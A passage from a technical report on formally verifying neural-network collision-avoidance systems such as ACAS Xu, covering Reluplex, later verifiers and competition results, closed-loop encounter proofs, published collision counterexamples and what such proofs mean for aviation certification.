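Proofs fit this list rather well, perhaps better than they fit a standard built around process, because a proof concerns the finished network and does not depend on how it was trained. The 2017 properties of the ACAS Xu networks describe behaviour, and a stability proof shows that a network's sensitivity is limited. Expected error and confidence are statistical, and completeness concerns the data, so a proof about the network's outputs would supply none of these. For each new product, the applicant would still have to negotiate which proofs count and what they replace. Until the two authorities recognise a common standard, a company selling in both markets may have to do that twice.

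## Proofs about single advisories from the networks

The value of a proof to a regulator depends on exactly what question the verifier answered. Write f for a network, X for a set of inputs and Y for a set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

For an ACAS Xu network, x holds the five inputs and f(x) the five scores. X is usually a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. Y is a condition on the scores, for example that "clear of conflict" does not have the best score. Such a claim covers one run of the network at one moment, so it is a single-advisory property. Researchers call it "open-loop" because the aircraft's response never feeds back into the calculation.

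Verifiers usually search X for a counterexample, which is an input whose output falls outside Y. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once. If verifiers can rule out every input in X, they have proved the property. Many searches run out of time before reaching either result.

### Why ReLU units make the problem hard

A network with one input and two ReLU units shows the difficulty. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

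y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The task is to prove that y is at most 1, which is true because y is the absolute value of x. The simplest automatic method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each quantity through the network. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too weak, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though both depend on x. It allows both to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

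Splitting on the sign of x solves this:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1.

The network is linear within each case, and linear problems are easy to solve. But the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these cannot occur because the network has only five inputs. Counting the regions into which each layer's units can cut a five-dimensional space lowers the upper bound to about 2 × 10³⁸, still far too many to check one by one.

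*Reluplex* includes an argument that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. Checking is easy here because a counterexample takes one run of the network. The other half of the argument shows that ReLU units can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. That is a logical "or". The expression 1 − a is "not". To get "and", one adds up the outputs of n such clauses and asks whether the total can reach n. (Extra units have to keep the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. For instance, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero on that range only at its two ends.) Any logic puzzle of this kind therefore becomes a question about a network, and a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such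 puzzle quickly. NP-completeness is a statement about the worst case, however, and a particular network may be much easier.

### How Reluplex works

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex"), on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex's main idea is to put off splitting for as long as possible.

1. Reluplex gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out. The network's weights supply linear equations between the variables. The box X and the opposite of the desired property supply their limits.
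2. Every variable starts at zero. When one lies outside its limits, the simplex method moves it back and rearranges the equations so that other variables absorb the change.
3. Once all the limits hold, Reluplex looks for a unit whose two variables contradict the ReLU function, such as an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. It corrects one of the two. This may push another variable outside its limits, which sends the search back to step 2.
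4. If the same unit has needed five corrections, Reluplex splits on it. One branch assumes that the unit is on and the other that it is off.
5. Along the way, Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the limits. If they show that a unit's input can never be negative, the unit is always on and needs no split.
6. If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the current branch is impossible. Reluplex goes back to the split that caused the contradiction, which may be several levels up.

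The search ends with a counterexample if all the constraints hold together, and with a proof if every branch turns out to be impossible.

*Reluplex* traces these steps on a network with the same equations as the toy case, checking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The output starts at 0, which is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and sets the first unit's output to 0.5 to match. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second unit's input −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. These values satisfy every constraint, so the search finds an answer without splitting.

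The ACAS Xu networks needed far fewer splits than the worst case. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, bound tightening often settled the rest. Proving one property on 41 networks took 1.5 million splits in total. Katz and colleagues also gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best of them solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

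### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Property 3 says that the network will not declare the conflict over when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its box X is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- bearing between −0.06 and 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees to either side of the nose);
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite;
- ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second;
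- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

The claim is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn.

The table gives all ten properties in words, with the results from 2017. Four properties apply to many of the 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. The times are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

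| No. | Claim | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Refuted on 35, proved on 1 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 hours |
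| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved | 28 hours |
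| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Altogether, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and timed out on 5.

Katz and colleagues drew different conclusions about the two refuted properties. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real mismatch with the lookup table, which simulations had also revealed, and they said that retraining would address it. They judged the violation of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. That explanation is reasonable, but the researchers still dropped a requirement after the networks had failed it. An applicant who did the same would have to convince the regulator that the requirement had been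 wrong from the start.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the input could alter the advisory, which is the stability property that EASA's LM-12 calls for. They took five arbitrary input points for one network and allowed every input to move by up to δ. At three of the points, Reluplex proved that the advisory stayed the same for the largest δ they tried, 0.1. At the other two, it proved this only for a δ of 0.025 or less. They also tried to prove stability for all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network side by side and therefore twice as many ReLU units, but they succeeded only for small networks.

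### Faster verifiers

Later verifiers rely less on simplex and more on quick estimates of what a network can output. Three approaches are common, and many tools combine them.

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that is sure to contain it. Intervals are the crudest choice. A zonotope is better because it describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, which preserves dependencies between quantities. In the toy case, ReLU(x) always lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−x) between −x/2 and −x/2 + 1/2. Adding the two cancels the x terms and shows that y lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property without any split. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes and divides the input box into smaller pieces when the estimate is too loose.

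Star sets can represent the possible values exactly. A star set consists of all points Vα + c for which Cα ≤ d, where α is a list of free variables, V and C are matrices, and c and d are vectors. A linear layer changes only V and c. If a ReLU unit's input can have either sign, the verifier splits the set by sign and zeroes that coordinate in the negative half. The number of sets can grow quickly, so tools such as nnenum and NNV start with rougher estimates and switch to exact sets when the estimates fail.

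The third approach, branch and bound with linear bounds, encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then for any α between 0 and 1,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The verifier carries these lines through the whole network to bound the output. If the bound is too weak, it splits on a unit or an input and repeats the calculation on each part, where the lines fit more closely. The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes α to make the bound as tight as possible. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

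Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on common problems and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports this year's results. The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the ten original properties but checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled every case within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and refuting 47. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using the coding agent Claude Code.

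The table below compares PyRAT's times with those from 2017. The comparison rests on the assumption that the competition numbers its cases in the order of the properties, which fits the pattern of results. PyRAT's times exclude its start-up, which takes about 7.5 seconds.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 hours for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | Proved on all 45 in about 73 seconds |
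| 5 | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | Timed out | Refuted in 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | Refuted in 11 hours | Refuted in 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 1.6 seconds |

Hardware accounts for part of the gain, since PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor. Splitting still matters too. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, settled only 92 of the 186 cases.

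Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks with Reluplex, which refuted it on 35 and proved it on one. On the same networks, the 2026 tools refuted it on 34 and proved it on two. Rounding errors in a verifier or a slight change in the competition's statement of the property could explain the difference.

PyRAT's times for all 186 cases add up to about five minutes, so engineers can repeat all the proofs after every round of training for networks of this size. Computing time is no longer a good reason to leave such proofs out of a certification application.

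Levy and Perl (2026) recommend statistical estimates over exact proofs for certification. Their argument in *Bounding the Black Box*, that NP-completeness makes exact proofs intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, is too strong as a general claim. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. However, those properties concern small changes to individual images, and proofs over large regions of input remain much harder for networks of that size.

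The objection hardly applies to the ACAS Xu networks. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on these networks in which a statistical tool took less than 16 minutes to estimate how often random changes to an input would alter the advisory. Its estimates came within 1% of an exact count that took hours. But counting all the violations in a region is harder than finding out whether there are any, which verifiers now often do in seconds. A random sample also cannot rule out rare violations, which may be the ones that matter in collision avoidance.

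### A flight-tested network that failed its checks

A network trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards and penalties in simulation rather than from a table of correct scores. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises a study by Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev of one such network from Boeing, which steers an aircraft around an intruder and back to its original course. The network had already flown in a controlled test with two aircraft. They analysed it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

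The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. Its task is to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 metres apart. That is a requirement on motion over time, but Marabou can check only linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The researchers therefore looked at the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart and asked whether the network's output would let the distance shrink. The distance d changes at the rate

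ḋ = v_i · cos α − v_o · cos φ

where v_o and v_i are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder. The angle φ lies between the ownship's heading after the turn and the line to the intruder, and α lies between the intruder's heading and the same line. If the speeds are equal and both angles are between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance shrinks exactly when α is greater than φ. This condition is linear, so Marabou can handle it. The researchers considered only cases in which a permitted turn could have prevented the violation.

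Marabou found violations at every intruder angle sampled. The network also behaved unexpectedly in five of six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach. It always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. In one case, changing the scaled inputs by just 0.02 switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

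A violation means only that the gap begins to close at the 2,000-metre boundary. It does not mean that a collision would follow, because the network might correct itself a second later. The researchers suspect that the violations occur because training rarely reached such states. Still, the network most needs to work at this boundary. The counterexamples also show engineers which situations to add to the training data, so a failed proof can be more useful during development than a successful one.

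### What ten proofs contribute to an approval

In 2018 the developers of the ACAS Xu networks suggested that future work with Reluplex might provide a way to certify the networks. Random tests would be a poor substitute for the proofs as evidence under EASA's LM-10. If engineers drew ten million states evenly from the whole input range, they could expect none, or at most one or two, to land in the box for property 3. Tests aimed at the box would cover it better but still leave gaps between the tested states.

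It is harder to judge whether these are the right requirements. Katz and colleagues chose the properties themselves, and two of the five researchers, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also helped to develop the networks. They wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, that regions with the same advisory contain no stray exceptions, and that strong turns do not appear when loss of vertical separation is a long way off. These aims are sensible for a research demonstration, but the properties did not come from a safety assessment of the aircraft, and the ACAS Xu standard was not published until three years later. For an approval, engineers would have to trace each requirement to a need of the wider system and explain why the box ends at 1,800 feet rather than 5,000.

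The boxes are also small. Bak and Tran give the networks' operating ranges as 0 to 60,760 feet for distance, a full circle for both angles, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship's speed and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder's. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of this input space, calculated by multiplying the fractions of each range that it covers. Property 4 covers no volume because it fixes the relative heading at exactly zero. Property 7 covers the whole input range of its network, but it is false. The proved properties together cover the most in the network for aircraft at the same altitude with no turn under way, at about 0.07% of the input space. For most of the other networks the figure is about 0.02%, nearly all of it from property 1, which applies only when the ownship is flying at about the speed of sound or faster and the intruder at no more than 36 knots.

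Volume is a crude measure, since a small region can contain the most dangerous encounters. The encounters in Property 3 are dangerous, but they leave too little time for a turn to help. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a turn at 3 degrees per second moves the ownship about 22 feet to the side. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but only when it is too late for any advisory to prevent a near mid-air collision. The property doesn't cover slower encounters, in which a turn might still help. It also allows any of the four turns, including one towards the intruder.

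Even if all ten properties hold, they do not amount to a specification, because a specification has to define what is acceptable in every state and the properties cover almost no states. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder dead ahead at 3,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues therefore call the properties "meta-properties" and distinguish them from agreement with the whole policy.

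More properties would help, especially ones derived from the geometry of collisions. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) derives the region in which each advisory is safe to give and approximates its edges with straight lines, so that Reluplex can check whether a network ever gives the advisory outside it. For networks trained on a simplified policy, the search found thousands of unsafe advisories. Such properties are easier to defend before a regulator because each one follows from a stated model of how the aircraft move.

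Cofer is fairly optimistic about networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and thinks engineers may be able to show that such applications, including ACAS Xu, have no unintended behaviour. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues similarly write in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* that compressed networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone can exhaustively verify that they are safe. Current verifiers are fast enough to make exhaustive verification a realistic aim for networks of this size, but only with a requirement that covers every state. The original lookup table could supply such a requirement. Another possible requirement is that the aircraft never collide. No property of a single advisory can establish this, although Julian and Kochenderfer have used proved limits on a network's outputs as building blocks for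 such a proof.

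## Proofs about whole encounters between aircraft

Two aircraft can collide even when a verifier has proved that each advisory is sensible on its own. Suppose an intruder is dead ahead at the same altitude, and the network is proved to always advise either a climb or a descent, each of which would avoid the intruder. If the network alternates between the two every second, the ownship flies almost level into the intruder. A single poor advisory, however, may do no harm if the network corrects it a second later.

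Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a loop that runs about once a second:

1. The current state (positions, headings, speeds and previous advisory) determines which network runs and what its inputs are.
2. The network's scores determine the new advisory.
3. Both aircraft move for one second while the ownship follows the advisory.
4. Their new positions and headings, together with the advisory just given, form the next state.

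A whole-encounter property holds if repeating this loop never leads to a near mid-air collision from any permitted starting state. Proving it requires a model of step 3, which covers how the ownship responds and what the intruder may do. No system can satisfy the property against every intruder, because a faster aircraft that keeps steering at the ownship will eventually reach it. Every such proof therefore limits the intruder's behavior, and the proof's value depends heavily on those limits.

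### Following every encounter forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer proved such properties for HCAS and VCAS by keeping track of every state an encounter could reach:

1. They divide the input space into small boxes, or cells. For each cell, a verifier called ReluVal finds all the advisories that the network might give somewhere inside it.
2. They mark the cells in which an encounter can begin, such as those at the edge of sensor range.
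3. For each marked cell and each of its possible advisories, they calculate a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. They mark all the cells that this region touches.
4. They repeat step 3 until they mark a cell that contains a near mid-air collision, or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no collision, the system is safe for all time, because further steps would only produce the same cells. The method is conservative. If the network advises a climb in one corner of a cell and a descent in another, the calculation allows both from every point in the cell. A proof of safety therefore also holds for the real network, but a proof can fail even when the real network is safe.

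The VCAS calculation is simple because the intruder stays level. Let h be the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration. After one second,

h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

The pilot responds at once, accelerating at 12.2 feet per second squared (about 0.38 g), or 13.4 for the stronger advisories, until the aircraft complies with the advisory. ReluVal took 5.54 processor-hours to answer 52.5 million queries about 653,600 cells. The aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation was lost, and the set of reachable states stopped changing 29 seconds later.

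Julian and Kochenderfer then let the accelerations vary. With variations of up to 5 feet per second squared either way, the proof still held, but the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet, one foot more than the limit. The proof failed at 6 feet per second squared. A variation of 5 covers more than the range of responses to climb and descend advisories that the VCAS table was designed for, so this part of the result is fairly robust.

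The network is less robust to pilot delay. When the pilot could take three seconds to respond, the analysis reached near mid-air collisions. A pilot still following an old advisory to climb may pass above the intruder, which leads the network to reverse its advice. The late response to that reversal can then cause another. Julian and Kochenderfer restored safety by adding a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal.

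HCAS was much harder because turning makes the geometry nonlinear. They retrained the networks to take the intruder's x and y position in place of its distance and bearing, which made the bounds tighter. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries, and ReluVal took 227 processor-hours. It proved a separation of 1,046 feet, for an ownship at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185 that flies perfectly straight. The ownship turns at exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second. (HCAS's own model has an average of 3 for strong turns.)

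That proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly, because a near mid-air collision became reachable. Networks retrained to alert more readily tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, a fifth of what the HCAS table allows for the intruder. Initial proof attempts with equal speeds failed, which Julian and Kochenderfer attribute to the conservative bounds. The proof also failed with position errors of up to 5% of the distance, because many cells then allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the network might keep switching between them until the aircraft met.

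### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analyzed the 45 original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. Dividing all five inputs into cells would have produced too many cells for the forward method, so they started from the collisions and worked backward.

1. They add a step that rounds the state before it enters the network, at first to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values get the same advisory, and running the network once shows which. No verifier is necessary.
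2. They divide the possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 sets, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or closing vertically.
3. For each set, they calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a known turn rate the motion is linear, so multiplying by the inverse of a matrix runs it backwards.
4. They keep only the earlier states in which the network would really have given the advisory in question.
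5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the networks' operating range ends.

If every search runs out of states, the system with rounding is safe. If one reaches the edge of the range, Bak and Tran pick a starting point from it and replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the rounding finer and search again. A collision found this way is therefore real within the model, which a forward analysis with cautious bounds cannot guarantee.

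The analysis favours the system by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so an intruder closing at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the 500-foot circle between two checks. Even so, the search usually found a collision in under a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

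#### A collision that the advisories caused

In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and a jet approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots). They are at the same altitude and 61,462 feet apart. The ownship is to the left of the jet's track and moving away from it. If both aircraft flew straight on, they would pass about 4,260 feet apart.

| Time (s) | Advisory | Distance (ft) | Right turn so far |
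|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear of conflict | 61,462 | 0° |
| 7 | Weak right | 54,540 | 0° |
| 18 | Weak right | 43,699 | 16.5° |
| 40 | Weak right | 21,883 | 49.5° |
| 54 | Strong right | 7,604 | 70.5° |
| 58 | Weak right | 3,418 | 82.5° |
| 61 | Strong right | 254 | 88.5° |

After seven seconds the network advises a right turn, towards the jet's track. By 18 seconds the two aircraft are flying almost parallel, and if the ownship stopped turning they would still miss each other by more than 2,600 feet. The network keeps advising right turns for another 43 seconds, until the jet is 254 feet away. At 114 feet per second, a weak turn has a radius of about 4,400 feet, so turning through nearly a quarter of a circle was enough to cover the distance by which the aircraft would have missed. Bak and Tran call this case particularly concerning because doing nothing would have been safe.

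Another of Bak and Tran's four published examples is less damning, because the aircraft would have come within about 490 feet of each other even without a turn. The ownship was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, and the aircraft still passed 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range or an advisory not to turn. In a third example, with an ownship at 964 feet per second, the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other, just under the 500-foot limit.

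#### Whether the network or the table was at fault

Bak and Tran did not replay any of these collisions with the lookup table, which is not public. The network may have introduced the bad advisories or copied them from the table. In one encounter that Julian and colleagues simulated, the table did not prevent a near mid-air collision that the network avoided by alerting seven seconds earlier. The table's designers minimised expected cost over many possible manoeuvres, so a turn that is best on average could be wrong for an intruder that flies straight.

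The fourth example points more towards the network as the cause. The ownship flies at 111 feet per second and the intruder at 390, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its bearing changes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, so a correctly built table should give them the same scores. But they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and training does not guarantee that the network's scores will match. Bak and Tran consider this jump in bearing a strong candidate for the root cause. HCAS networks that take x and y positions as inputs have no such break in the intruder's position.

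Engineers need to know what caused the collision before they can repair the system. If the table also turns the ownship into the jet's path, a network that matched the table in every state would reproduce the collision.

#### Where the networks did avoid collisions

Bak and Tran proved the system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second when the networks' inputs were rounded. The proof took about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found collisions again. The proof has little practical use because 1,000 feet per second is 592 knots, faster than airliners cruise. It also doesn't cover the networks without the rounding step.

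The larger ACAS Xu networks also passed at the fixed HCAS speeds, again with rounding. The search took 60.6 seconds, or at most about 2 processor-hours on that server, compared with 227 processor-hours for the forward analysis of HCAS. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of rounding, because the forward method can also model sensor error and imprecise turns.

Random simulation would have found the problem but not its extent. An average of 17 in every 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude ended in a near mid-air collision. In these encounters, the ownship's speed averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder's 998. In 150 million such simulations, no such collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

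### Proofs with no time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid simulating the encounter at all. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that interact with moving objects. The claim they want to prove has the form

start → [(control ; motion)*] separated

where the star means "any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The claim therefore covers an encounter of any length. Because nobody could carry a whole network through a proof in this logic, they split the work:

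1. They begin with a control envelope, a set of rules that may permit several actions in each state. In their cruise-control example, the car may always brake, and may do something else if certain conditions on distance and speed hold.
2. The envelope's safety proof supplies an invariant, a set of states that contains no collisions and that permitted actions never leave.
3. An existing tool turns the envelope into a formula that is true exactly when an action is permitted in a given state.
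4. A network verifier checks that in every state in the invariant, the network's choice satisfies the formula.

If step 4 succeeds, the network only issues advisories that the envelope permits, so the aircraft never leave the invariant and never collide. The check is a single-advisory property, but unlike the ten properties from 2017, it is derived from the physics of the encounter and covers the whole invariant.

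For collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope from earlier proofs about ACAS X tables. Its formulas contain products and squares of the variables, but ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions. Like Julian and colleagues in 2019, they started with linear approximations, but they then tested each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. They also divided the problem into 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

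The analysis used VCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, one network for each previous advisory. It covered encounters with an intruder in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation, and ran on a laptop processor.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
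| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network reverses the previous advisory from a climb to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

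The two safe results have limited scope. Once either of those networks advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, an unsafe network takes over in the next second. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, so it cannot catch a network that issues one too early. A partial check with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even for the two safe networks.

Julian and Kochenderfer had proved VCAS safe for level intruders, but they analysed different, smaller networks and considered only states that an encounter can reach from its beginning. Their result can therefore be consistent with the six failures out of eight. Teuber and colleagues check every state in the invariant, including some that may never arise because earlier advisories would have steered the aircraft elsewhere. Their counterexamples show that the networks give unsafe advice in some states in the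 invariant, but not that an encounter starting at the edge of sensor range would reach those states. The advantage of their stricter standard is that a proof does not depend on how the encounter began.

Modellers using the logic must also write down every assumption, which can reveal other errors. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the approach to a neural network that drives a car on a highway. They proved that their single-lane model is collision-free for trips of any length, and while doing so found that the written specification and the simulator did not match.

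Few other tools can handle both unlimited time and realistic motion. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) splits a goal that required both into two weaker ones, because one of its tools could not handle unlimited time and the other could not handle differential equations.

### What general-purpose tools can verify

The methods above either target collision avoidance or need a ready-made envelope. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested two more general tools, NNV and nnenum, on ten whole encounters with the original ACAS Xu networks. Both tools propagate star sets forwards through the networks and the aircraft's motion. The aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are used. Each test fixes the aircraft's speeds and lets the ownship start anywhere in a strip 10,000 feet by 400 feet.

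Both tools proved all ten encounters safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or 39 hours. Much of the difference arises because nnenum divides the set of states only when it has to and replaces the curved motion with a local linear approximation. The tools' simulations disagreed somewhat in two of the ten encounters. In one, the ownship's sideways position differed by an average of 243 feet, which the researchers think may come from how the tools solve or implement the equations of motion. The discrepancy did not affect the verdict because the aircraft stayed much further apart than the limit, but an applicant would have to explain it before offering either tool's output as evidence.

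One of the ten encounters is a chase from behind, with the intruder at 900 feet per second and the ownship at 463. The proof that this encounter is safe does not contradict the collision Bak and Tran found, which occurred at different speeds, 1,100 and 114 feet per second. Ten strips of starting positions at ten pairs of speeds leave most of the operating range unexamined, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend to cover it. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed a series of increasingly hard problems, ending with the full range of positions, headings and speeds. They judged the last one to be beyond the verification tools of the time.

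Progress since then has been mostly on smaller systems. An annual competition for closed-loop tools used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five participating tools, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four. The collision avoidance benchmark is a version of VCAS with nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends branch and bound to feedback systems and includes cruise control among its test problems.

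### Why a collision counts for more than a proof

A claim that ACAS Xu keeps aircraft apart covers every encounter in its operating range. Encounters with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flies straight are the easy cases. A single collision in these cases disproves the claim, but proving that all of them are safe does not show that ACAS Xu keeps aircraft apart when intruders turn, sensors err or pilots hesitate.

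Harder encounters do seem to produce worse results. Sheikhi and Bak simulated a million random encounters for each of several intruder behaviours. When the intruder flew straight, 0.0008% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. When it held a constant turn, between 0.041% and 0.060% did, at least 50 times as many. Similarly, Julian and Kochenderfer's HCAS proof no longer held once they allowed position errors or more than a slight variation in turn rates.

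A counterexample is strong evidence only if the encounter could happen in service. United States flight rules limit most aircraft below 10,000 feet to 250 knots, so a jet flying at 652 knots would not normally overtake a drone at low altitude. An applicant might exclude such encounters by restricting where the drone may fly. That restriction would not exclude the fourth example, in which the intruder flies at 231 knots and the ownship at 66.

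The simplified loop may also leave out something that protects the aircraft. Bak and Tran ran only the networks, whereas the complete system adjusts the scores in flight and can advise climbs and descents as well as turns. Julian and Kochenderfer's rule against repeated reversals shows that a small addition like this can make an unsafe system safe. The four collisions are therefore strong evidence against using the networks alone, but weaker evidence against a complete ACAS Xu that contains them. Engineers could find out whether the complete system prevents these collisions by replaying the encounters on it, and an applicant who proposed to use these networks should expect a regulator to ask for that test.

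A proof under favourable assumptions can still support an approval if the applicant narrows the operating conditions to match it. For HCAS, the conditions would be limited to one pair of speeds and intruders that hardly turn, which no operator could guarantee. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes manoeuvring intruders by assuming that the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8 or not at all. It then derives guarantees about the probability of a collision for networks based on VCAS. Such a guarantee is closer to the way designers judge the lookup table, but it depends on the accuracy of the assumed probabilities.

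## Proofs that the network agrees with the original table

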